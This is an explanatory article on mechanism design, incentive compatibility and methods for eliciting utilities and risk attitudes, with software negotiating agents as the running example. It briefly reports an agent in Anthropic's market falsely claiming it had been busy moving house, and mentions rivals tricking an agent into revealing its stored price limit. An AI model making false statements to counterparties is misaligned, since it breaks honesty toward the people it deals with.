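# Mechanism design and preference elicitation for artificial agents

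## What an agent reports, to whom, and why it might misreport

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that will produce it. The result might be that a licence goes to the company that values it most, or that a village builds a bridge only if the bridge is worth its cost. Finding such rules is difficult because people know things about themselves that the rule-maker does not, and they may benefit from hiding them. Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking questions or observing choices. Software agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people need both. Such an agent has to learn the wishes of its principal, the person it acts for, and may then have to report some of them to others.

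Suppose a person would pay at most 100 dollars for a used bicycle and tells this to a software agent, which then negotiates with a seller's agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar real purchase. In December 2025, the company had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, wrote each person's answers into the instructions of a separate agent, and let the agents trade in a chat channel with no further human input. One buyer's agent announced that it had up to 100 dollars for any sort of bicycle. A seller's agent suggested about 75 dollars for a folding bicycle in poor repair, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they agreed on 65. Every participant had received a budget of 100 dollars, so that figure was not a measure of what a bicycle was worth to this buyer. Anthropic ran the market several times, and in a run where a weaker model acted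 for the seller, the same buyer got the same bicycle for 38 dollars.

A purchase like this can involve three kinds of report, and each can go wrong in a different way. The buyer reports to her own agent. She has little obvious motive to deceive it, but she may not know her own limit, or a ten-minute interview may fail to bring it out. The agent may then report to a mechanism, such as a marketplace operator that collects sealed figures from buyers and sellers and uses a published rule to decide who trades and at what price. Whether the agent should enter the true limit of 100 depends on the rule. Alternatively, the agent may report directly to the seller's agent. The seller's side can immediately use whatever it learns, and a seller who knows that the limit is 100 has little reason to settle for 65.

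### Types, mechanisms and honest reports

Economists call an agent's private information its type and write it $\theta_i$ for agent $i$. In the bicycle case, the type is a single number, the buyer's valuation $v_i = 100$, which is the most she would pay for the bicycle. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. For purchases, the usual simple form is valuation minus price, $u_i = v_i - p$. Buying the bicycle at 65 gives the buyer a utility of 35, while buying it at 100 leaves her no better off than not buying it.

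A mechanism is a rule that turns messages into an outcome and, where money changes hands, payments. If the agents send messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the outcome is $g(m_1, \dots, m_n)$. A strategy $s_i$ fixes the message that each type sends, $m_i = s_i(\theta_i)$. It is a dominant strategy if it does at least as well as any other whatever the other agents send:

$$u_i(g(s_i(\theta_i), m_{-i}), \theta_i) \ge u_i(g(m_i, m_{-i}), \theta_i) \quad \text{for every } m_i \text{ and } m_{-i},$$

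where $m_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's messages. Equilibrium is a weaker condition. Each agent's strategy has to be a best reply only to the strategies that the others actually use, so the inequality need hold only for $m_{-i} = s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$, or on average over the others' possible types if the agent does not know them.

Now let the messages be reports of types. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if no agent gains by reporting a false type $\theta_i'$ in place of the true one:

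$$u_i(g(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i) \ge u_i(g(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta_i).$$

If reporting truthfully is an agent's best choice whatever the others report, truth is a dominant strategy and the mechanism is strategyproof. Often truthful reporting is best only on average, and only when the others are honest too. Economists call such a mechanism Bayesian incentive-compatible, but an agent in it needs some beliefs about the others to conclude that it should be honest.

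Some sensible rules give agents a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a meeting scheduler that adds up the utilities people state for each day and picks the day with the highest total.

| Day | Alice | Bob | Cory | Total, all honest | Total if Alice reports 2 for Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
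| Tuesday | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 13 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 |

If everyone reports honestly, the scheduler picks Tuesday. Alice prefers Wednesday, and she gets it by writing 2 instead of 8, which leaves Bob worse off by 4 and Cory by 1. The scheduler doesn't penalize her for exaggerating.

### Utility when the outcome is uncertain

A valuation is enough for choosing between sure things. The bicycle agent soon faces a gamble, though: take the bicycle at 65 now, or insist on 40 and risk losing it to someone else. The standard way to compare gambles is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome $x_k$ by its probability $p_k$ and adds up the results:

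$$U = \sum_k p_k\, u(x_k).$$

The buyer gains 35 at a price of 65 and would gain 60 at a price of 40. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average gain, the agent should hold out when the chance of success is above 35/60, or about 58%. If her utility grows with the square root of the gain, she is more cautious, and the chance must be above $\sqrt{35/60}$, or about 76%. Both buyers have a limit of 100, so an agent that knows only the limit cannot tell them apart. If the chance is 65%, it should hold out for the risk-neutral buyer but not for the cautious one.

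In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles fit this formula. In the form now standard there are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
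- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when a third gamble C replaces the same share of each.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, she has a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The axioms require consistency but no particular attitude to risk, so the cautious buyer is as rational as the bold one, and a buyer's agent has to find out which she is.

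### The revelation principle

The revelation principle lets a designer skip most of the search through possible schemes of bids, offers and counter-offers for one that works well even though agents may lie. Any result that a mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by a mechanism in which agents simply report their types and truth-telling is an equilibrium.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which a seller gains by misreporting an item's value to a mediator. The item is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. The mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer reports the higher one, arranges a sale at the midpoint of the two reports. A seller with value 0 who expects an honest buyer would average 30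 by telling the truth, since the price would be 10 or 50 with equal probability. It would average 45 by claiming 80, since the item would sell for 90 half the time and otherwise not sell.

If the seller claims 80 in every case, a buyer with value 100 still does best to report it truthfully, because she pays 90 and gains 10, whereas claiming 20 would get her nothing. Neither side wants to change its report, so this is an equilibrium. If the mediator instead enters 80 on the seller's behalf, whatever the seller reports, an honest seller gets exactly what the lying seller got before and so has no reason to lie.

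The general proof is the same trick. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets it out in a few lines. Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which an agent of type $t$ sends the message $m(t)$. Build a new mechanism that asks for a type and feeds the matching message into the old rules:

$$g^*(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = g(s_1(\theta_1), \dots, s_n(\theta_n)).$$

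If type $t$ could gain by reporting $t'$, it could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending $m(t')$ instead of $m(t)$, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium. *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the construction as a program that lies optimally for the agent.

So if no honest mechanism achieves a result, no mechanism achieves it in equilibrium. The principle does not improve anybody's outcome, though. In the bicycle example, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 20 could both gain from a sale, but the seller's lie prevents it, and so does the honest version of the mechanism.

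To build in the lies, the operator must also know which equilibrium the agents would have played. The example has at least one other equilibrium, in which the buyer always claims 20, the seller is honest, and the bicycle sells for 10 whenever it is worth 0 to the seller. A mediator who builds in the wrong lie changes the price by 80 dollars. The principle also does not rule out worse equilibria alongside the honest one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes this gap and credits Eric Maskin's 1977 work with the first general answer to it, a theory of mechanisms whose equilibria are all good.

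Honest reporting also depends on the operator. Myerson assumes a trustworthy mediator to whom everyone reports separately and in confidence. In his improved version of the midpoint rule, two eager traders, with values 0 and 100, trade at 50. If only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6 at a price that favours the other (80 if the seller is reluctant). An eager seller then expects 33.33 whether it lies or tells the truth, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if the seller learns that the buyer has already reported 100, lying is worth 5/6 of 80, or 66.67, while the truth is worth 50. The operator must also keep to the rule after learning that the buyer reported 100, when a price of 99 becomes tempting.

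The last assumption is that an agent can report its whole type. A buyer bidding on one bicycle only has to report one number, but a buyer interested in any combination of 30 items would have to report values for more than a billion bundles, which is impractical.

### From economics to software agents

These ideas came out of an argument about whether markets or planners run an economy better. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economic institutions exist to communicate what scattered individuals know, and Leonid Hurwicz gave that idea a mathematical form. In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a rule that assigns outcomes, and in 1972 he added incentive compatibility, in the strong, dominant-strategy sense. He also proved that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism that leaves every participant at least as well off as staying out can make honesty a dominant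 strategy and still achieve all the possible gains from trade. Allan Gibbard stated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it over the following years. In Moscow, V.N. Burkov had formulated a related "fair play principle" in 1969. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) reports that the two schools did not cite each other early on.

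Computer scientists took up the subject in the early 1990s. In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony agreeing on how the agents in their pocket computers will arrange meetings with one another. No company can program the others' agents, and no agent will share information unless that serves its own user. The designers can only agree on rules, knowing that a clever designer will have an agent hide part of its workload if that gives it an advantage. Their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) develops this analysis at length. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein explain that game theory suits this purpose because it assumes players fix a complete rule of behaviour before play begins. A program can hardly avoid doing this, although people rarely do.

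Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, agreed that the "hyper-rational" player of game theory might describe software better than it describes people. But he saw two problems that human traders mostly escape. First, a useful buying agent has to know its owner's price limit, and a seller who learns that limit can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just below it. Second, an agent's limit can be exploited even if it stays secret. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its minimum, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer a little at a time until the agent accepts, paying barely more than the minimum.

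Chavez and Maes's *Kasbah*, from the following year, had much the same weakness. Users of this online marketplace, such as a student who must sell a bicycle before leaving college, give a selling agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The asking price falls along a fixed curve and reaches the minimum at about the deadline. Any other agent may ask what the current price is at any time, so a patient buyer with no rivals needs only to wait for the price to fall.

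Varian proposed choosing rules under which an agent does best by reporting its true limit, as in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Secrecy then matters less, and the revelation principle suggested to him that such rules can achieve any outcome that other rules can. This works for a single sale under a reliable operator, but it doesn't help two agents haggling in a chat channel, where no operator enforces the rules. Varian also noted in a footnote that sellers can use records of past behaviour to estimate what a buyer will pay, so an honest bid in one sale can raise the opening price in the next.

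### What changes when the participants are software

Software agents are easy to copy. Anthropic ran four versions of its market at once, with agents for the same 69 people in each, and only one version counted. An opponent who obtains a copy of the seller's agent can rehearse the negotiation a thousand times in private and then make the offer that did best, while a human haggler gets one attempt.

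A person can keep her price limit in her head, but her agent stores it in code or written instructions, which a rival may read or trick the agent into repeating. Inspection can also help the principal. A buyer who bargains in person can say that 60 is her final offer, but she can't prove it. If she can prove to the seller that her agent's code refuses every price above 60, the seller gains nothing by holding out for 70.

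The theorems assume an agent that pursues its own utility, but a language-model agent follows instructions. When one of Anthropic's employees asked for the manner of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent haggled for the bicycle in that voice. The same agent told the whole market about its 100 dollars, which is odd for a buyer trying to pay as little as possible. A proof that honesty is the best strategy under some rule predicts what a utility maximiser will do, but a language model may be honest under a rule that punishes honesty, or may misreport when it has nothing to gain.

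Varian presumed that software agents would compute much better than people. The agents in Anthropic's market varied in ability. The bicycle was an extreme case, but across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, where the median price was $12. Some agents made errors no human trader would make. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. This was false and served no purpose in the negotiation, so no change in the payments would have given the agent a reason to leave it out.

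## Measuring a utility function from choices between gambles

An agent can find out how a buyer feels about risk by asking her to choose between gambles. If she maximises expected utility, every pair of options that she finds equally good gives the agent an equation that her utility function must satisfy.

### The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent

The standard gamble fixes the outcomes and varies the probability:

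1. Choose a best and a worst outcome, say a gain of 100 dollars and a gain of nothing, and set $u(100) = 1$ and $u(0) = 0$. This is allowed because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary.
2. Pick an outcome in between, such as a sure 25 dollars.
3. Offer the buyer either the sure 25 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Raise $p$ if she takes the sure money and lower it if she takes the gamble, until she finds the two equally good.
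4. Record that $p$ as the utility of 25, because at this point $u(25) = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$.

The certainty-equivalent method keeps the probability fixed and varies the sure amount. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble. Suppose the buyer's utility is the square root of her gain. An even gamble on 0 or 100 then has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Her certainty equivalent is 25, because the square root of 25 is 5, even though the gamble pays 50 on average. On the scale from 0 to 1, $u(25) = 0.5$. The standard gamble gives the same result, since she would be indifferent at $p = 0.5$. More even gambles give more points on the utility curve. Her certainty equivalent is 6.25 for an even gamble on 0 or 25, so $u(6.25) = 0.25$, and 56.25 for one on 25 or 100, so $u(56.25) = 0.75$.

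Asking her to rate each outcome from 0 to 100 would be easier, but Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that the theory doesn't imply such ratings are the right numbers for computing expected utility. Someone who maximises expected utility perfectly could still give ratings that rise along a quite different curve from their utility function.

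### When people weight probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured certainty equivalents for 25 graduate students, each over three one-hour sessions. They did not ask for the figure outright. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student accepted or rejected each one. A second list of seven then covered the range where the answers had switched, and the midpoint of the final gap counted as the certainty equivalent. The students received a flat 25 dollars whatever they answered, so a careless answer cost them nothing. For a chance of winning 100 dollars, the median answers were these:

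| Chance of winning 100 | Average payoff | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 14 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 36 |
| 75% | 75 | 52 |
| 95% | 95 | 78 |

No single utility function of the usual kind fits this table. If utility is a power of the gain, $u(x) = x^a$, the answer of 36 implies an exponent of about 0.68, which describes a cautious person, while the answer of 14 implies an exponent of about 1.5, which describes someone who likes risk. The pattern reversed for losses. Of the 25 students, 22 took risks for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided risk for likely gains and unlikely losses.

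Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people do not use probabilities at face value. A gamble that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and a smaller gain $y$ otherwise has the value

$$w(p)\,u(x) + (1 - w(p))\,u(y), \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the weight equals the probability and the formula is ordinary expected utility. The median estimate of $\gamma$ for gains was 0.61, which gives a probability of 0.05 a weight of about 0.13 and a probability of 0.5 a weight of about 0.42. The median exponent of the utility function was 0.88, so most of the apparent caution about 50–50 gambles came from the weights rather than the curvature of the utility function.

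Classical methods fail when people weight probabilities this way. Suppose a buyer does so but values every dollar equally, so her utility is a straight line. She values an even gamble on 0 or 100 at 42. An agent that assumes expected utility records $u(42) = 0.5$ and wrongly concludes that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. She then values an even gamble on 0 or 42 at about 18, so the agent assigns 18 a utility of 0.25. But she values a 25% chance of 100 at 29, so the agent has to assign 29 the same utility, which contradicts her earlier answers.

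One remedy is to keep the familiar questions and correct the answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, took the sizes of the distortions from prospect theory, undid them in each answer, and found that the standard gamble and the certainty-equivalent method then agreed. This works for a group if the average distortion is about right, but it is much less reliable for one person. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average sensitivity to probability of 0.68, where 1 means no distortion. So the distortion is real, but estimates varied widely from study to study, and the studies' recorded characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best single predictor of the results was how the experimenters asked the question.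 For example, lists that vary the probability gave higher sensitivity than lists that vary the sure amount, though the studies differed in other ways too. An agent that corrects its principal's answers using other people's average distortion may therefore replace one error with another.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's own method needs no correction, because the probability cancels out. It compares two gambles on the same event. Suppose a coin toss decides. Option A pays 16 dollars on heads and 9 on tails. Option B pays nothing on tails, and the questioner raises its prize for heads until the buyer finds the options equally good. Call that prize $x_1$. The questioner then puts $x_1$ in place of the 16 in option A and asks again, which gives $x_2$. If heads has weight $\pi$ in her choices and tails has weight $1 - \pi$, her two answers mean that

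$$\pi u(x_1) + (1-\pi)u(0) = \pi u(16) + (1-\pi)u(9),$$
$$\pi u(x_2) + (1-\pi)u(0) = \pi u(x_1) + (1-\pi)u(9).$$

Rearranging both gives

$$u(x_2) - u(x_1) = u(x_1) - u(16) = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\bigl(u(9) - u(0)\bigr).$$

The steps from 16 to $x_1$ and from $x_1$ to $x_2$ are therefore equal in utility, whatever $\pi$ is. A buyer with square-root utility and no distortion answers 49 and then 100. Her steps widen from 33 to 51 dollars, which shows that each extra dollar is worth less to her as she gains more. The buyer with straight-line utility who counts a probability of one half as 0.42 answers about 28 and then about 41. The distortion widens both of her steps but leaves them equal, so the agent correctly infers that her utility is a straight line. It can then find her weights by asking for a certainty equivalent. If she states 42, she counts a half as 0.42.

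In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome. The prizes for tails must therefore stay below all the prizes for heads.

Wakker and Deneffe tested the trade-off method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing an operation without knowing which disease they had. The common operation gave 5 years of life with one disease and 6 with the other. The new one gave 2 years with the first disease, and each participant stated how many years it would have to give with the second. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5, so by this method the step from 6 to 11.3 years covers a quarter of the utility between 6 and 31.5. When 20 of the participants answered standard-gamble questions about their own figures, their answers put this step at 0.535 of the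 utility on average, instead of 0.25. Certainty equivalents gave results between the two. In a second experiment, about money, the standard gamble gave 0.358 where the trade-off method implied 0.25, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the trade-off results.

A doctor's software that relied on the standard gamble would estimate that the first 5 or so extra years were worth slightly more to these people than the next 20 together. The trade-off figures imply that the first 5 or so were worth only a third as much as the next 20. The experiment cannot prove that the trade-off figures are correct, because nobody knows the participants' true utilities and the trade-off questions always came first. Their derivation favours them, because it holds under both expected utility and prospect theory.

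One drawback of the method is that errors accumulate, because each answer is used in the next question. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the typical error in the ninth value is three times that in the first. The questioner also cannot choose where the sequence ends, and four participants ran out of years before the last question. Respondents can also take a shortcut and add the same amount every time. Sixteen people across the two experiments gave evenly spaced answers, and it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether they had linear utility or were taking this shortcut.

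### When nobody knows the probabilities

The participants in the medical experiment never learned the exact probability of either disease. Most decisions also lack exact probabilities. For example, no one can tell the buyer's agent the exact probability that a seller will accept 40 dollars for the bicycle.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to get both beliefs and utilities out of choices in such cases. His theory ranks acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. To learn whether the buyer thinks rain tomorrow more likely than a price cut, offer her 100 dollars if it rains or 100 dollars if the seller cuts the price. The prizes are the same, so her choice can only reflect which event she thinks more likely. To turn this ranking into numbers, compare each event with the results of fair coin tosses. If she would rather bet on rain than on an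 event that covers 5 of the 16 possible results of four tosses, but not on one that covers 6, her probability of rain lies between 5/16 and 6/16. More tosses narrow the range. Once the agent has her probabilities, it can find her utilities as before. Savage proved that if her choices satisfy his axioms, she ranks acts by

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is what act $f$ yields in state $s$.

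Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the derivation requires an outcome to have the same value in every state. If the prize were a day's use of a bicycle instead of 100 dollars, the buyer might bet on dry weather because cycling is better in the dry, and her choice would be weak evidence about the forecast.

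In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that are inconsistent with any set of probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the known urn. If they prefer the known urn for red, their probability of drawing red from the unknown urn must be below one half. The same reasoning puts black below one half, so the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities "ambiguity", and they call the preference for the known urn "ambiguity aversion".

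Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that permits it. In maxmin expected utility, the person has a set $C$ of probabilities that she considers possible and judges each act by the worst of them:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If she thinks red makes up between 40% and 60% of the unknown urn and her utility is linear in money, a 100-dollar bet on red is worth 40 dollars to her, and so is a bet on black. The bet on the known urn is worth 50 dollars. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on is also worth 50 dollars, because she then wins half the time whatever the mix. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom and add a preference for such hedges as another axiom.

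The choice of rule affects what an agent should do. The risk-neutral bicycle buyer should hold out for the lower price if the chance of success is above 58%. If she can say only that the chance is between 50% and 75%, an agent that uses the midpoint holds out, while one that follows the maxmin rule accepts the current offer.

Matching probabilities measure how strongly a person dislikes ambiguity. The experimenter offers her a choice between 100 dollars if the ball from the unknown urn is red and 100 dollars with a known probability $m$, then adjusts $m$ until she is indifferent. Because the prizes are identical, neither the shape of her utility function nor any distortion of known probabilities affects the result. The buyer in the example has a matching probability of 0.4 for red and 0.4 for black. The shortfall, $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$, is an index of her ambiguity aversion, and it would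 be zero if she followed Savage's axioms. Asking about both colours is essential because a single answer of 0.4 could also come from someone who is neutral towards ambiguity and thinks red is less likely than black.

### Whether an agent should copy the weights

Suppose an agent has established that its principal's utility is linear in money and that she weights probabilities like the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study. She can either take 35 dollars for certain or accept a 65% chance of gaining 60 dollars. The gamble's expected utility is equivalent to 39 dollars, so an agent that corrects her weights would turn down the sure 35 dollars. She treats the 65% chance as about 50%, values the gamble at about 30 dollars, and would take the sure payment. Even with these measurements, the agent still needs to know whether her weights are a mistake.

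Analysts who want to correct departures from expected utility can cite Kahneman and Tversky, who wrote in their first paper on prospect theory, in 1979, that such departures "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences" (quoted in Wakker 2025, *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*). On this view, prospect theory describes the distortions so that an adviser can remove them and recover the person's true tastes. Wakker and Deneffe also wanted analysts to show clients their inconsistencies and ask them to resolve these themselves.

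*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) gave experimental support for treating the weights as mistakes. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of 25 dollars, and riskless copies of them, such as 10% of 25 dollars for certain. This copy is worth exactly 2.50 dollars, yet participants' valuations of the copies showed the same distortions, often as strongly. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and traced the match to the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, answered that among those who made no errors, the distortion disappears at the median but remains at the mean. So it is still unclear how common the error is among people who understand the task. An agent with a single principal can ask her to value both a lottery and its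 riskless copy. If she values half of 100 dollars at 42, the agent should help her with the arithmetic. If she values it at 50 but an even chance of 100 at 42, an arithmetic error does not explain the lower value.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that such an attitude can be reasonable. The standard illustration comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked in 1953 for a choice between A and B and another between C and D:

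| Gamble | Nothing | 1 million dollars | 5 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no utility function allows both preferences. With payoffs in millions, preferring A to B means that $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$, and preferring D to C means the reverse. The choices violate the independence axiom, because the pair A and B differs from the pair C and D only in the outcome that both gambles in each pair give with 89% probability.

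Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, objects that expected utility gives people no room to care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. A guarantees a million and B does not, whereas neither C nor D guarantees anything. Risk-weighted expected utility makes room for this. List the outcomes from worst to best as $x_1, \dots, x_n$, begin with the worst, and add each improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability $P_i$ of getting at least that much:

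$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\bigl(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\bigr).$$

With $r(p) = p$ this is expected utility. Suppose instead that $r(p) = p^2$, which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain, and that nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then A scores 1 and B scores $0.99^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.990$, while C scores $0.11^2 = 0.012$ and D scores $2 \times 0.10^2 = 0.020$. The common choices, A over B and D over C, are therefore consistent under this rule.

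For a gamble with two possible gains, Buchak's formula is the same as Tversky and Kahneman's, with $r$ in place of $w$. Both theories therefore fit the buyer who states 42 equally well, and more gambles of that kind would not show whether her weight of 0.42 comes from misjudging the probability or from a considered wish for safety.

The case against Buchak rests on independence. Only one of the possible outcomes will happen, so it seems odd that an outcome's contribution to a gamble's value should depend on what would have happened otherwise. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, adds that the popularity of the Allais choices may have no bearing on whether they are rational. The review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions that expected utility can also be kept by redescribing the outcomes. Ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse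 than just ending up with nothing. But redescription creates a serious problem for measurement, because if the utility of an outcome can depend on the gamble it came from, an agent can no longer use the buyer's answers about one gamble to infer what she would want in another.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, treat this as a design choice. An AI agent can represent the user and copy her attitude to risk, or it can be a tool whose attitude to risk the developer sets or limits. They point out that an agent that copies a user's recklessness can endanger other people. That is a reason to limit what an agent copies, but it doesn't apply to a buyer who is too careful about a bicycle. If she still prefers the sure 35 after the agent has shown her the average payoffs, it is hard to see whose interests the agent would serve by refusing it.

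### Missing preferences

All the methods so far assume that the buyer can rank any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to expected utility, including goods that people cannot rank. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may not think that either is better or that they are equally good.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from a missing ranking. Suppose the buyer cannot choose between a touring bicycle and a folding one, each priced at 65 dollars. If she is indifferent, a one-dollar discount on the touring bicycle will settle the matter. If she has no ranking of the two, she may still be unable to choose when the touring bicycle costs 60 dollars, even though she prefers it at 60 to the same bicycle at 65. Indifference could not produce this pattern, because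 transitivity would make the cheaper touring bicycle better than the folding one.

Representing such preferences takes a set of utility functions instead of one. The buyer prefers one option to another only if every function in the set assigns it a higher utility. In the 1980s, Truman Bewley applied the same idea to beliefs. In his model, a person with several possible probabilities prefers one act to another only if it is better under all of them. Unlike the maxmin rule, Bewley's rule may leave two acts unranked.

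A questionnaire that requires an answer to every question hides gaps in a person's preferences. A buyer with no view on whether an even chance of 100 dollars is better than a sure amount between 30 and 45 will still tick a box on every line, and the program will record a single certainty equivalent, perhaps 36 today and 42 next week. Tversky and Kahneman's computer rejected inconsistent answers and showed the question again, which removes slips but may also remove signs that a student had no settled ranking. When they repeated six gambles in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. Inattention could also explain this, so unstable answers alone don't prove that a preference is missing.

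Developers of language models commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers, with no way to say that the two are incomparable. A person forced to choose may pick at random and later reverse her choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to an AI assistant that learns from her choices. An assistant has less reason to defer to a human whom it takes to be irrational. An option to answer "I can't compare these" would help, although some respondents will use it to avoid thinking. Repeating the question with a small discount on one side can help to distinguish them from respondents who really can't compare the two.

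Recent software for financial advice also keeps a set of utility functions, but for a different reason. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, start with all the functions an investor might have and design gambles to eliminate them until one remains. Their set represents what the adviser does not yet know, and they assume that the investor's preferences are complete and fit expected utility. If the investor has no ranking in some range, the program will keep presenting gambles there, and her arbitrary answers will determine how it invests her money.

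## Reward schemes that make an honest answer the best answer

A questioner can measure preferences only if people answer carefully and honestly. A flat fee, like the one Tversky and Kahneman paid their students, rewards neither care nor honesty. Tying the payment to the answers gives people a reason to take care, but a badly designed payment also gives them a reason to misreport their preferences. The respondent must also want the reward, which is easy to arrange for people, but it is much less clear that this can be done for AI systems.

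### Buying at a random price

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to find out what an item is worth to someone:

1. The buyer states the most she would pay for the bicycle.
2. The questioner draws a price at random, say between 0 and 150 dollars.
3. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

The figure she states affects whether she buys the bicycle but not what she pays for it. Suppose her true valuation is $v$, she states $r$, and the draw gives a price $p$. If she overstates, so that $r > v$, the outcome changes only when $v < p \le r$, and then she pays more than the bicycle is worth to her. If she understates, the outcome changes only when $r < p \le v$, and then she misses a purchase that would have gained her $v - p$. At every other price, the outcome is the same as if she had stated $v$.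 Stating $v$ is therefore a dominant strategy, however the questioner draws the price. A second-price auction works the same way, with the highest rival bid in place of the random price.

The penalty for a small error is tiny, though. If all prices between 0 and 150 are equally likely, misstating a valuation of 100 by $d$ dollars costs $d^2/300$ on average, which is 1.33 dollars for an error of 20 and 8 cents for an error of 5.

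The buyer may also need to try the bicycle before she knows what it is worth to her. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that the procedure can fall short when people have to spend time or money to get such information. For example, suppose she thinks the bicycle is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140 dollars to her. Finding out which with a test ride would raise her expected gain from 33.33 to 38.67 dollars. If the ride takes time she values at more than 5.33 dollars, she does better to skip it and state 100, which is honest but will be off by 40 dollars either way.

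### When the item is a gamble

Experimenters have often used the same procedure to find certainty equivalents. In the version that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden describe, a person owns a gamble and states the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells. Otherwise, she keeps the gamble and plays it out.

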